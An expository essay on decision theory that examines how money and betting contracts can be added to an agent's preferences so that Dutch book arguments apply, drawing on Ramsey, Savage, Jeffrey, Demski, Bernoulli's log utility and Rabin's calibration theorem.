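# Adding money and contracts to an agent's preferences so that Dutch book arguments apply

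## Why a Dutch book argument needs more than a preference ordering

A Dutch book is a set of trades, each acceptable to the agent who makes them, that together leave her worse off however things turn out. A Dutch book argument defends a rule of rationality by showing that an agent who breaks it is open to such a set of trades. The rule is most often that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. Frank Ramsey raised the idea in passing in "Truth and Probability" (1926), and Bruno de Finetti built a theory of personal probability on it in 1937. Nobody is sure where the name comes from. Alan Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, mentions a story about canny Dutch merchants of the seventeenth century but considers it speculative. Sherman Lehman, in *On confirmation and rational betting* (1955), gave the phrase as the bookmakers' term for a book that loses whatever happens.

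A book is a collection of bets, so a Dutch book argument starts from the prices at which an agent will buy and sell bets. Much of decision theory starts instead from an agent's preferences, and she may never have thought about a bet. Making a book against her requires adding money and bets to the things she ranks, and the way they are added affects what the book can show.

### Preferences and propositions

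A preference ordering ranks options from worse to better and allows ties. A ≺ B means that the agent prefers B to A, A ∼ B means that she is indifferent between them, and A ⪯ B means that either of these holds. To count as an ordering, a ranking must be complete and transitive. It is complete if, for every pair of options, she prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them. Having no view about a pair is different from being indifferent, and it makes her preferences incomplete. The ranking is transitive if A ⪯ C whenever A ⪯ B and B ⪯ C. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea violates transitivity, so her preferences can't be listed from worst to best.

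An agent can rank many kinds of things. Consumer theory covers only bundles of goods and services, but, as *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* points out, people also have preferences about whether Apple's stock doubles or a hurricane strikes Puerto Rico. These are propositions, which can be true or false. An agent who can consider "I go for a walk" and "it rains" can also consider "I go for a walk and it rains", "I go for a walk or it rains", and "it does not rain". A collection of propositions closed under "and", "or" and "not" is a Boolean algebra. It contains a proposition that is always true, written ⊤, and one that is never true, written ⊥.

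Abram Demski uses propositions of this sort in *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II*, a forum post that tries to justify as much of decision theory as possible with Dutch-book-style arguments. The options need not be mutually exclusive, so an agent can say whether she would rather be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller. Demski starts with a choice function rather than a preference ordering. Given any set of propositions, the function picks out the ones the agent would be willing to choose. It must always return at least one, which takes the place of the completeness axiom, and it may return several, which allows for indifference. He does not assume transitivity, because he wants to derive it.

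### Bets, contracts and betting quotients

De Finetti described a bet with two numbers, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* follows him. The stake S is the total amount at issue, and the betting quotient q is the fraction of it that the buyer puts in. She pays qS and receives S if the proposition is true and nothing if it is false, so her net result is S − qS or −qS. With a stake of $10 and a quotient of 0.4, she pays $4 and either gains $6 or loses $4 overall.

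A contract [P, m] pays the amount m if proposition P turns out true and nothing otherwise. The bet just described is a purchase of the contract [rain, $10] for $4. The price of a contract, for a particular agent, is the amount of money she treats as equal in value to it. For a contract that pays $1, the price in dollars equals the betting quotient. Contracts can also pay in something other than dollars. In *Coherence*, Brian Skyrms explains de Finetti's theory with contracts that pay a pound of gold.

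The standard presentation also assumes that the agent will either buy or sell a contract at her price, so the most she would pay for it equals the least she would accept. A seller takes the price now and owes m if P comes true. If she sells [rain, $1] for 40 cents, she gains 40 cents if it stays dry and loses 60 cents if it rains. Buying [no rain, $1] for 60 cents would have the same result. In general, selling a £1 contract on a proposition for £x amounts to buying a £1 contract on its negation for £(1 − x), a result that Wolfgang Schwarz sets as an exercise in his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*.

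### A book on the weather

Suppose an agent prices [rain, $1] and [no rain, $1] at 40 cents each. An opponent buys both contracts from her.

| | It rains | It does not rain |
|---|---|---|
| Received for the two contracts | +80¢ | +80¢ |
| Paid out on [rain, $1] | −100¢ | 0 |
| Paid out on [no rain, $1] | 0 | −100¢ |
| Net result | −20¢ | −20¢ |

Each sale looks reasonable on its own. Forty cents is a fair price for the rain contract if the chance of rain is 40%, and for the no-rain contract if the chance of a dry day is 40%. The trouble is that she holds both prices at once. Selling the rain contract for 40 cents had the same effect as buying a no-rain contract for 60, so she has effectively bought a no-rain contract for 60 cents and sold one for 40. Brad Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, regards valuing the same thing in two different ways as the real fault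 and the lost money as a dramatic way of showing it, though philosophers dispute what a sure loss proves.

If she had priced both contracts at 60 cents, the opponent would instead have sold them to her for $1.20 and paid back $1. Only prices that add up to $1 protect her from both losses.

### The probability axioms and the two theorems

That last condition is a special case of the laws of probability. With Q(A) for the agent's betting quotient on A, there are three axioms:

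- Non-negativity: Q(A) is at least 0.
- Normalization: Q(A) = 1 if A is a tautology, a proposition true by logic alone.
- Finite additivity: Q(A or B) = Q(A) + Q(B) if A and B cannot both be true.

"It rains or it does not rain" is a tautology, so its quotient must be 1. Its two halves exclude each other, so their quotients must add up to 1, but the quotients of the agent in the example added up to 0.8.

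The Dutch book theorem generalizes the example. If a set of betting quotients violates any of the axioms, some set of bets at those quotients guarantees a net loss to one side. Since the opponent chooses who buys and who sells, he can put the agent on the losing side.

The Dutch book theorem does not by itself give anyone a reason to obey the probability axioms, because people who obey them might also be open to sure losses. Hájek calls this a gaping loophole. The converse Dutch book theorem closes it by showing that if a set of betting quotients obeys the axioms, no set of bets at those quotients guarantees a loss. Lehman and John Kemeny proved this independently in 1955, Kemeny in *Fair bets and inductive probabilities*. Kemeny was interested in the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's theory of how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis. Carnap's critics had complained that the theory simply laid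 down the probability axioms, and Kemeny set out to show that the axioms are exactly the conditions for fair betting.

Both theorems depend on exactly how they are stated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if "tautology" covers only the truths of propositional logic, an agent can satisfy all three axioms and still face a certain loss by betting against "if b has property F, then something has property F". That sentence is a logical truth, but not a truth of propositional logic. Kemeny and Lehman also restricted the opponent to finitely many bets.

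### What a ranking leaves out

Both theorems assume a given set of betting quotients. The statement "I prefer a walk to a film" does not provide any, because the speaker has compared two ways of spending an afternoon without comparing either to a sum of money or ranking a contract on rain against anything.

Asking her about rain directly may not help. Suppose she dislikes rain and ranks no rain first, ⊤ second and rain last. Since ⊤ is true whatever happens, it represents her current situation, with the weather still undecided. She could have this ranking whether she thinks rain is almost certain or very unlikely, because either way she would welcome news of a dry day and regret news of a wet one. Yet she might pay 95 cents for the contract [rain, $1] in the first case and 5 cents in the second.

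A richer preference ranking can contain enough information to determine an agent's probabilities. Ramsey's essay also contains an early form of what are now called representation theorems. Such a theorem shows that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, including transitivity, she ranks options as if by expected utility, the average value of their possible outcomes weighted by probability. The theorem yields these probabilities without an opponent or a loss. Hájek observes that this threatens to make the Dutch book argument redundant, because the theorem has already established the conclusion. For the Dutch book argument to add support, it must derive the agent's betting prices from weaker assumptions.

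Even the familiar money pump argument for transitivity uses money, which the agent's original preferences do not cover. In the version in Schwarz's *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Starting with C, she pays a penny to swap it for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C, so she ends up with C again but three pence poorer. The first swap requires her to prefer B with a penny less to C, and her original preferences do not include that comparison. Schwarz explicitly assumes that her preference for B is strong enough to survive the fee.

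### Extending the ordering

The missing comparisons have to come from an extension of the original preferences to a larger class of items, which Demski calls prospects. A prospect (P, m, c) combines a proposition P taken as true, an amount of money m, and a collection of contracts c. For example, (film, $5, ∅) is a film plus five dollars, where ∅ means no contracts, and (⊤, 0, {[rain, $1]}) is the present situation plus a contract on rain. The agent can then price a contract by comparing prospects, just as she ranks a walk against a film. If she is indifferent between (⊤, 0, {[rain, $1]}) and (⊤, 40¢, ∅), her price for the rain contract is 40 cents.

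An extension must first of all keep the agent's original rankings. If she prefers a walk to a film, she must also prefer (walk, 0, ∅) to (film, 0, ∅). An extension that ranks all prospects without money or contracts as the original preferences do is a conservative extension. Without this property, a Dutch book against the extended preferences would be a book against an agent with different preferences. She can still prefer (film, $5, ∅) to (walk, 0, ∅), because the original preferences don't rank a film with five dollars attached.

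A Dutch book argument requires prices, which a preference ordering alone may not provide. If an agent would not give up her walk for a film plus any sum of money, no sum equals the difference in value between the two. Demski sets conditions on money that exclude such cases.

The hardest requirement is that the extension should not assume the conclusion. Pricing a contract by multiplying its payoff by the probability that it pays presupposes that the agent has probabilities, which is what the argument was meant to establish. The weather example contains a subtler case. An agent might be willing to sell either contract for 40 cents but, having sold one, ask 60 cents for the other. She then takes in a dollar, pays out a dollar, and loses nothing. The book works only if the price of the second contract stays the same after the first sale. Armendt gives much of his paper to the objection that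 Dutch book arguments presuppose this, which he calls the value-independence of bets. The objection has some force because a premise about how the values of separate contracts combine is close to the axiom that their quotients add.

The conditions on money can also build in assumptions about the original preferences. If only agents with orderly preferences could satisfy these conditions, adding money would make all other agents count as irrational before any trade took place. To avoid this, Demski wants conditions that any preferences over propositions could meet. Some assumptions are still necessary. Armendt thinks it is a mistake to expect a Dutch book argument to prove "out of thin air" that people have degrees of belief that guide action, and the same goes for proving that they have prices. But we can ask that each assumption be explicit where it enters the argument.

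That suggests an order for the work. The first step is to specify the objects of preference, because a contract has to be about something. The second is to specify the currency, since a dollar may matter less to a rich agent than to a poor one. Next come conditions on how the currency behaves, and a check that the old rankings survive them. We need all of this before we can determine the price of a single contract. Single prices are enough to catch an agent who sells a $1 contract on a tautology for 90 cents, but additivity depends on how the prices of several contracts combine. These steps don't yet address the walk and the film, so we also have to connect the prices of contracts with the value of outcomes, such as a walk in the rain or a walk in the dry. The last step is to ask whether the price of a contract on rain measures how strongly the agent believes it will rain, and whether a loss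 in imaginary money reveals a fault in preferences that never involved money.

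## Choosing what the agent's preferences range over

To find out how strongly an agent believes it will rain, we can offer her a prize if it rains. Her original preferences may cover both rain and the prize, but the offer makes the prize depend on rain. Decision theorists disagree about whether to represent the offer as a gamble, a function, or another proposition. She has to rank the offer before she can put a price on it, and each representation requires her to imagine something different.

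Let the prize be a picnic hamper, which is worth having in any weather but worth more on a dry day. Suppose that the agent thinks there is a one in four chance of rain and that she values the four possible outcomes like this:

| | It rains | It does not rain |
|---|---|---|
| Hamper | 6 | 10 |
| No hamper | 0 | 2 |

### Ramsey's gambles

In "Truth and Probability", Ramsey started from a ranking of whole courses of the world and added gambles of the form "α if p, β if not". He imagined someone with "the power of the Almighty" asking the subject whether she would rather have one world for certain, or a second world if p is true and a third if p is false. Elliott reconstructs the procedure step by step in *Ramsey Without Ethical Neutrality* (2017). The subject's answers depend on both how much she wants the outcomes and how strongly she believes p, so Ramsey needed a way to separate the two.

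He began by looking for a proposition that she believes to degree one half. Suppose she prefers X to Y, yet is indifferent between "X if p, Y if not" and "Y if p, X if not". Write b for her degree of belief in p, and let X and Y also stand for the values of the outcomes. If she ranks gambles by expected utility, then

bX + (1 − b)Y = bY + (1 − b)X,

which simplifies to (2b − 1)(X − Y) = 0. Since X and Y differ in value, b must be one half.

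Rain would give the wrong answer here. "A hamper if it rains, none if not" is worth 6b + 2(1 − b), and the reverse gamble is worth 0b + 10(1 − b). These are equal when b is 4/7, so an agent indifferent between them would think rain somewhat more likely than not. Ramsey therefore required p to be ethically neutral, meaning that whether p is true makes no difference to how she values anything else. Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, defines p as ethically neutral when every proposition Q is exactly as good as both "Q and p" and "Q and not p". The usual candidate is a coin landing heads.

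There may be no such propositions. Elliott discusses an objection from the philosopher Howard Sobel, who does not care whether the number of hairs on Dan Quayle's head is even, but would care in a world where he had bet on it. Elliott replies that Ramsey was comparing worlds that differ only in p, so any bets pay the same in both. Elliott is more worried that Ramsey's talk of such worlds relies on logical atomism, the theory that the world consists of elementary facts that can each vary while all the others stay the same. Few philosophers now accept this theory.

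Bradley concedes more to the objection. Heads matters to anyone considering "a hamper if heads", so no proposition is neutral with respect to every gamble. He therefore requires neutrality only with respect to other propositions. A contract on a coin toss gives its holder a reason to care how the coin lands, so any Dutch book argument that uses neutral propositions needs some such restriction.

One neutral proposition p, which the agent believes to degree one half, is enough to build a scale of value. We assign 0 to some outcome and 1 to a better one. An outcome gets 0.5 if she finds it exactly as good as a gamble that yields one of these if p is true and the other if p is false, and repeating the process gives the remaining values. More generally, the difference in value between α and β equals the difference between γ and δ if she is indifferent between "α if p, δ if not" and "β if p, γ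 if not". Each outcome has a weight of one half, so her indifference means that α + δ = β + γ. The zero and unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature.

Ramsey could then measure her belief in any other proposition. If α for certain is as good as "β if p, γ if not", then α = bβ + (1 − b)γ, and so

b = (α − γ)/(β − γ).

Here p no longer has to be ethically neutral, but β must include the truth of p and γ its falsity. In the hamper example, β is a hamper on a wet day, worth 6, and γ is a dry day without one, worth 2. If she finds the gamble as good as an outcome worth 3, her degree of belief in rain is (3 − 2)/(6 − 2), or one quarter. If the outcomes left out the weather, a hamper would be worth 9 on average and no hamper 1.5, and the formula would instead give (3 − 1.5)/(9 − 1.5), or 0.2.

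Ramsey's formula is a betting quotient in which the stake, β − γ, and the price, α − γ, are amounts of value rather than money. To derive it, he assumed that people choose by expected utility, at least approximately. Bradley defends this assumption by arguing that Ramsey's aim was to measure belief, and that all measurement relies on some theory of the thing measured. But a Dutch book argument meant to justify expected utility can't begin by assuming it.

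The method also requires the agent to compare worlds described in almost complete detail and to imagine that someone can deliver any of them. Ramsey's axioms require an outcome midway in value between any two, so there must be infinitely many outcomes.

### Savage's acts and known chances

Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), divided the agent's world into three kinds of thing. States are features of the world outside her control, consequences are what she cares about, and acts are functions from states to consequences. For example, the act "a hamper if it rains" assigns a hamper to rain and no hamper to dry weather. Savage inferred beliefs from choices between acts with the same prize. If she would rather receive a hamper if it rains than if a coin lands heads, she thinks rain is more likely than heads. Comparing rain with more and more finely divided events, such as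 the outcomes of long runs of coin tosses, turns these comparisons into numerical probabilities.

For this to work, a hamper must be worth the same in every state. Bradley (2015) explains in *Decision Theory with a Human Face* that Savage solved this problem by describing consequences so fully that nothing else about the state affects their value. "A hamper" is then too vague, so we need "a hamper in the rain" and "a hamper on a dry day".

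This creates a problem, because Savage counted every function from states to consequences as an act. With two states and four consequences, there are sixteen acts. Only four of them match rain with a wet consequence and dry weather with a dry one. The other twelve are contradictory, like the act that produces a picnic in the rain if it doesn't rain.

The contradictory acts include the constant acts, which have the same consequence in every state. Savage needed these acts to compare consequences. In this example all four constant acts are impossible, since nobody can guarantee a picnic in the rain whatever the weather.

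We could try to describe the consequences without mentioning the weather, perhaps by how much pleasure the hamper brings. Bradley doubts that people can usually do this. His example is health insurance, where the value of an income depends on the buyer's health. To remove this dependence, the buyer would have to specify, in describing each consequence, her psychological wellbeing and the support she could expect from friends, family, charities and the state.

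He also points out that Savage required the chances of the states to be independent of the act. Fire insurance can violate this requirement by making the owner careless and so making a fire more likely, whereas a promised hamper won't change the weather. Anyone who adds contracts to an agent's preferences has to consider whether a contract could change the chances of the states it depends on.

Other theories avoid constant acts but need something equally strange. In *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of his book *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*, James Joyce criticises Peter Fishburn's theory for assuming that there are mitigators, acts that can offset any good or bad event. For example, one such act would make someone indifferent between an asteroid destroying all life in five minutes and a thousand years of peace. Joyce accepts some demanding axioms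 if they require only that an agent's preferences could be extended to satisfy them, not that she already has all those preferences. He thinks this weaker reading doesn't make constant acts or mitigators acceptable, because a reasonable agent may regard them as impossible. The same concern applies if we assume that some ordinary sum of money would compensate for any event, because that again assumes mitigators.

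Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann, in *A Definition of Subjective Probability* (1963), made measurement easier by adding lotteries with known chances. In their theory an act assigns a lottery, such as a spin of a roulette wheel, to each state. To measure an agent's belief in rain, we find the chance x at which the agent is indifferent between receiving a hamper if it rains and receiving one with chance x whatever the weather. We don't need to divide the states more and more finely, because the wheel already provides a scale.

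The method still gives the wrong degree of belief when the prize is a hamper. A lottery that gives a hamper with chance x is worth 9x + 1.5(1 − x), and the gamble is worth 3, so she is indifferent between them when x is 0.2. Her real degree of belief is 0.25. The two numbers differ because a hamper adds 6 to the value of a wet day and 8 to the value of a dry one. Anscombe and Aumann rule this out by assuming that the prizes have the same relative values in every state.

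Their agent must also imagine a wheel whose chances she knows, and be indifferent to whether it spins before or after the weather is settled. This is easier than imagining impossible picnics, but it assumes that the world contains known chances and that she already reasons about them correctly. Demski wanted to avoid structural assumptions like these, which require the agent to already believe in fair coins or something like them.

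### Ranking propositions only

Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) and Ethan Bolker's related work have no separate class of gambles or acts. Jeffrey thought the division between states and consequences depends on who is deciding. In Bradley's example, rain is a state for a farmer but a consequence for a shaman who performs rain dances. Jeffrey therefore treated both as propositions, and an act as a proposition the agent can make true at will. The agent ranks every proposition in the algebra except the contradiction, ⊥.

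It isn't obvious which proposition corresponds to a hamper if it rains. One candidate is "it rains and I get a hamper, or it stays dry and I don't". For Jeffrey, the value of a proposition is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each would be if the proposition were true. Suppose the agent thinks that, whatever the weather, she has one chance in a hundred of getting a hamper. The wet case then has a probability of 0.0025 and the dry case 0.7425, so the proposition is worth

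(6 × 0.0025 + 2 × 0.7425)/0.745,

or about 2.01.

Ramsey's gamble was worth 3. The values differ because learning that the proposition is true would mainly be evidence that the day will be dry, whereas the gamble leaves the chance of rain at a quarter. Bradley (2006) explains the general case in *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory*. The value of "C if X, D if not" depends on the probability of X, whereas the value of a proposition depends on the probabilities of its different cases given that it is true. He concludes that Savage's theory and Jeffrey's apply to different kinds of prospect and are not really rivals.

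A better candidate is "the shop has promised me a hamper if it rains". This proposition is worth 3 if the agent trusts the shop and the promise doesn't change how likely she thinks rain is. Jeffrey's theory can therefore include bets, but only those that the agent thinks could exist. A Dutch book argument needs a price for a contract on every proposition in the algebra, and Jeffrey's theory doesn't guarantee that she thinks all these contracts could exist.

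Jeffrey and Bolker had to recover probabilities without gambles, and they did so partly through an axiom called impartiality. Suppose that A and B are incompatible and equally good, and that C is incompatible with both and better than either. If A and B are equally probable, then "A or C" is as good as "B or C". If A is more probable than B, it lowers the average more, so "A or C" is worse. The comparison therefore shows whether A and B are equally probable, and impartiality requires that the result not depend on the choice of C. Bolker (1998), in *The Logic of Decision*, a talk at a symposium in Jeffrey's honour, described the axiom as a "thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles".

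The agent doesn't need preferences over impossible acts, but the theory also requires an algebra in which every proposition other than ⊥ can be divided into more specific ones without end. Even then, critics complain that her preferences don't determine a unique set of probabilities, as Joyce (2022) notes in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*.

### Jeffrey's objection to gambles

Jeffrey thought the main virtue of his theory was that it "makes no use of the notion of a gamble" (quoted in the forum post *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*). He avoided gambles because a gamble links two propositions, and the agent may not believe that anything could link them.

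Ramsey's method allows any prize, even one that the agent doesn't believe rain tomorrow could bring about. Offering her a hamper if it rains causes no problem, since a shop could easily make that offer. But suppose the prize is a thousand years of peace. To take the offer seriously, she would have to believe in a strange law of nature, or in someone able to grant world peace and willing to make it depend on the weather. Such a person might well control the weather too, so once she believes in him, her degree of belief in rain may no longer be a quarter. The method would then measure her new belief instead of her old one.

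Elliott credits Jeffrey with pointing out that convincing someone that we have godlike powers would drastically change her beliefs before we had measured them. Ramsey criticised an earlier method of measuring belief by bets because the offer of a bet might change the subject's opinion. Elliott remarks that this criticism applies more strongly to Ramsey's own procedure.

Savage's acts face the same difficulty. In an example from Bradley, a traveller may think she can ensure that she arrives on time if traffic is light and late if it is heavy. She need not think she can ensure the reverse, but Savage requires her to rank that act as well. Bolker thought it unreasonable to ask people for preferences about lotteries they think could never occur.

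One reply, which Elliott attributes to Bradley (2001), is to ask the agent to choose as if the options were available, without changing her beliefs about the propositions involved. She can then consider peace if it rains while still thinking that the chance of rain is a quarter. Elliott thinks this helps to the extent that people can do it, and they do something similar when they follow a fantasy novel without revising their beliefs about physics. The reply deals with the worry that the offer changes her beliefs. It does less to show that she ought to have preferences about options she considers impossible, or that any she has must be consistent.

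Bradley offers another reply to Jeffrey's objection, arguing that Ramsey's method escapes it under one interpretation. He considers the word "gamble" misleading and instead calls gambles conditional prospects, the kind of possibility that people express by saying "if it's hot today, it will rain tomorrow". Such a sentence can be true without anyone having arranged the connection between the heat and the rain.

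His later unified theory ranks conditional prospects alongside ordinary propositions. He wants the degree of belief in "Y if X" to equal the probability of Y given X, but results by David Lewis and others show that this causes problems if conditionals obey the same logic as ordinary propositions. He therefore gives up the assumption that conditionals form a Boolean algebra.

Small money bets on everyday events largely escape Jeffrey's objection, because most people already believe that bookmakers exist. But the objection applies again when we require a contract on every proposition. For example, nobody could collect on a contract that pays $1 if everyone dies tomorrow, so an agent who took the offer literally would have to imagine a survivor.

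### Money and contracts beside the proposition

Demski's prospects (P, m, c) leave the agent's algebra of propositions unchanged and keep the money m and the set of contracts c outside it. P can be any proposition except ⊥. A $10 prize if it rains is written (⊤, 0, {[rain, $10]}). If it rains, P changes from ⊤ to "rain", m rises by $10, and the contract disappears. Contracts pay only money, so a hamper can appear only in P, as in (rain and hamper, 0, ∅), and the triples have no direct equivalent of "a hamper if it rains".

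Demski represents the agent's contracts as a multiset, which records how many copies of each contract the agent holds. An ordinary set can't record this. Two copies of [rain, $1] pay $2 if it rains, but the set {[rain, $1], [rain, $1]} is the same as {[rain, $1]}, which pays only $1. The agent can hold only finitely many different contracts at once.

Demski takes the counts from the same number system as the money, so the agent can hold half a contract or a negative number of contracts. Half a copy of [rain, $2] pays $1 if it rains. A count of −1 for [rain, $1] means she owes $1 if it rains, as she would after selling the contract.

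Demski calls this an unfortunate complication, but he needs it to prove that the value of a contract is proportional to the amount it pays. The proof relies on n copies of [rain, m] paying the same as one copy of [rain, nm]. To get from a contract that pays $3 to one that pays $1, n has to be one third.

This notation can describe the same payment in many ways. Two copies of [rain, $1], one copy of [rain, $2] and half a copy of [rain, $4] each pay $2 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't. The form of a triple doesn't require the agent to value these equally. If she should, that must follow from an argument or from a condition on how she ranks triples, such as the conditions Demski adds separately.

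The triples include every combination of a proposition, a sum of money and a finite collection of contracts. They resemble Savage's acts in this way, but they don't require the agent to imagine a wet picnic on a dry day. Demski describes the money and contracts as totally imaginary, so the agent doesn't have to believe that the weather could cause anyone to pay her. She still has to consider imaginary payments while keeping her view of the real world fixed, much as in Bradley's "as if" reply to Jeffrey.

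For some propositions, it is a substantial demand that the contract not affect whether they are true. A real contract that paid the agent $1,000 if she went for a walk would almost certainly get her to go. If we want the contract's price to reflect how likely she thought a walk was beforehand, we have to stipulate that the contract has no such influence.

The money must also be separate from anything her propositions describe. If m stood for dollars in her bank account, the triple (I have no money, $1,000, ∅) would be contradictory.

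## Choosing a currency for the bets

In a prospect (P, m, c), m is an amount of some currency, and the agent's prices depend on which currency it is. She must always want more of it, or a guaranteed loss would not bother her. An extra unit must also be worth the same to her however much she already has. Otherwise her price for a contract reflects both how likely she thinks it is to pay and how much the payment would matter to her. Dollars meet the first condition for almost everyone but usually fail the second.

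### Prices in dollars

Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that a small gain in wealth adds utility in proportion to its size and in inverse proportion to the wealth a person already has. As Ben Lynn explains in *Daniel Bernoulli's Utility*, it follows that utility is the logarithm of wealth. Going from $100 to $200 is then worth as much as going from $200 to $400.

Suppose an agent with this utility function has $100 and believes A to degree one half. If she buys the contract [A, $100] for b dollars, she will have 200 − b if A is true and 100 − b if it is false. At the highest price she would pay, buying is exactly as good as keeping her $100:

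½ log(200 − b) + ½ log(100 − b) = log 100.

This simplifies to (200 − b)(100 − b) = 10,000, and the solution she can afford is $38.20. She would pay the same for [not-A, $100], because she thinks A and not-A equally likely.

If she sells [A, $100] for s dollars, she will have s if A is true and 100 + s if it is false. The lowest price she will accept satisfies s(100 + s) = 10,000, so she wants at least $61.80. A gift of the contract would leave her with $200 or $100, which is as good as having $141.42 for certain, so she would find it as good as a gift of $41.42 in cash.

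For a $1 contract, her highest buying price satisfies (101 − b)(100 − b) = 10,000, and the three figures almost agree:

| | [A, $1] | [A, $100] |
|---|---|---|
| Most she would pay for it | 49.9¢ | $38.20 |
| Cash gift she finds equally good | 49.9¢ | $41.42 |
| Least she would accept for selling it | 50.1¢ | $61.80 |

If equal amounts of money added equal value, the figures would be 50 cents and $50 throughout.

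An opponent who mistakes $38.20 for a betting quotient will think that she believes A and not-A to degree 0.382 each, and will hope to buy both contracts from her for $76.40 and collect $100. But she won't sell the first contract for less than $61.80. After that sale she will accept $38.20 for the second, because the two sales together leave her with $100 whatever happens. She takes in $100 and pays out $100, so she loses nothing.

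No other series of trades would do better for him. She accepts a trade only if it doesn't lower her expected utility, given the contracts she already holds. A sure loss would leave her with less than $100 whether A is true or false, so her expected utility would be below the log 100 she started with. At least one trade in the series must therefore have lowered her expected utility, and she would have refused it.

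She can still lose money on average. If she already owns the $100 contract, she will sell it for $41.42 to someone who expects it to pay $50. Demski's *Weird Things About Money* considers the objection that others can exploit a risk-averse agent in this way, for instance by selling her insurance. (Someone is risk averse if she prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average payoff, and risk neutral if she cares only about the average.) A commenter replied that she is paying for stability. The sale is not a Dutch book, because the buyer loses $41.42 if A is false.

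Demski also gives a reason for treating money this way that doesn't depend on how much pleasure it buys. If an investment triples the stake half the time and loses it all the other half, someone who maximizes her expected dollars will invest everything in every round. After five rounds her expected wealth is about 7.6 times what she started with, but she has only one chance in 32 of having anything left. Someone who maximizes the expected logarithm of her wealth will invest a quarter of it each round. This is the Kelly criterion, a rule for choosing the size of a bet, and Demski cites a theorem that bettors who follow it eventually dominate a diverse market. Under a Dutch book argument that required everyone to value each dollar equally, this cautious policy would be irrational.

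### Small stakes

De Finetti's solution was to keep the stakes small, which nearly works for the agent with $100. The highest price she would pay, as a fraction of the payoff, is 0.382 for a $100 contract, 0.49875 for a $1 contract and 0.4999875 for a one-cent contract. Greater wealth has the same effect as smaller stakes, because only the size of the bet relative to her wealth matters. With $10,000, she would pay up to $49.88 for the $100 contract.

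At any stake above zero, her buying prices for A and not-A still add up to slightly less than the payoff. We can't tell from the price of a $1 contract whether she believes A to degree 0.5 and has logarithmic utility, or believes it to degree 0.49875 and values every dollar equally.

Shrinking the bet also gives her less reason to think about it. Ramsey noted that people may have a "reluctance to bother with trifles". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that some stakes may be neither too large nor too small, but restricting bets to this range leaves fewer situations in which anyone could make a book. Even a $10 bet can have consequences that its payoffs leave out. A commenter on Demski's post pointed out that losing might mean a trip to the cash machine, which could easily outweigh a possible profit of ten cents.

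A harder problem is that many people seem to be risk averse even when little is at stake. *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries* (Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout, 2012) reports systematic evidence of this at normal laboratory stakes. The economist Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that the diminishing value of money can't plausibly explain this risk aversion.

*Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* gives the example of someone who always refuses an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $10.10, only because of the shape of her utility function. She must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining all the money in the world.

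She refuses the bet only if the next $10.10 is worth no more to her than the last $10. The average value of a dollar therefore falls by about 1% from one ten-dollar stretch of wealth to the next. If she would refuse the bet at every level of wealth, these falls compound, and all possible gains together are worth only about $1,000 to her at the current value of a dollar. As her wealth decreases, the value of a dollar rises at the same rate, so losing $1,000 costs her the equivalent of about $1,700.

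The proof depends on her refusing the small bet however rich she becomes. The agent with logarithmic utility doesn't, because she refuses it when she has $100 but accepts it once she has more than $1,010. In the discussion of Demski's post, one reader thought this condition made the result less relevant to real people. Another replied with examples from Rabin that assume less. If someone refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $105 whenever her lifetime wealth is below $350,000, then at $340,000 she will also refuse an even chance of losing $4,000 or gaining $635,670. This assumes nothing about her utility above $350,000 except that the value of an extra dollar doesn't start to rise.

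The theorem shows that noticeable risk aversion over small bets probably has some source other than a gently curved utility function, so reducing the stakes may not remove it. It doesn't show that small stakes fail for an agent whose only departure from risk neutrality is such a function. Replacing expected utility with another theory doesn't automatically help, because Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, showed that arguments like Rabin's apply to many of the alternatives.

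### Payoffs in utility

We could instead state the payoffs in units that the agent values equally. For the agent with logarithmic utility, let one unit be a doubling of her wealth. A contract that pays one unit if A is true should then cost her half a unit. Paying half a unit takes her from $100 to $70.71. If A is true, her wealth then doubles to $141.42, and if A is false, she stays at $70.71. The gain and the loss are both half a unit, so she is indifferent to buying the contract. If she also buys a similar contract on not-A, she pays one unit in total and receives one unit whether or not A is true.

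The price now reveals her belief, but we had to know her utility function to choose the unit. Nobody can hand over a unit of utility, and the number of dollars worth one unit to her changes with her wealth. If we learn her utilities from a representation theorem like Ramsey's, we face Hájek's worry that the Dutch book argument is redundant.

Demski thinks the close link between utility and the money in these arguments is not a coincidence, and suggests defining utility as the quantity for which such arguments work. That definition explains why payoffs in utility suit these arguments so well, but it leaves open whether a given agent has any such quantity.

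A proposal on an online forum answers this by defining a currency through tests on the agent's preferences. A currency is a map, written $, from numbers to outcomes, so that $(3) is the outcome that counts as having three units. A lottery X assigns a number to each state of the world, and $(X) is the act that produces the corresponding outcome in each state. For an agent with transitive preferences, the map is a valid currency if it passes the following tests:

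- She prefers one lottery to another if it gives a higher number in every state.
- For any lottery X, either she prefers $(X) to $(0), or she prefers $(−X) to $(0), or she finds all three equally good.
- For any lotteries X and Y, she prefers $(X + Y) to $(X) exactly when she prefers $(Y) to $(0).

The second test requires that if the agent dislikes one side of a bet, she likes the other. Dollars fail it for the agent with logarithmic utility. Lynn gives the example of someone with 100 ducats who considers betting 50 on a coin toss. The bet would leave that person with 50 or 150, which is as good as having 86.60 for certain. Swapping sides gives the same two possibilities, so she prefers no bet to either side. Doublings pass the test because winning or losing half a doubling on the toss is as good to her as not betting.

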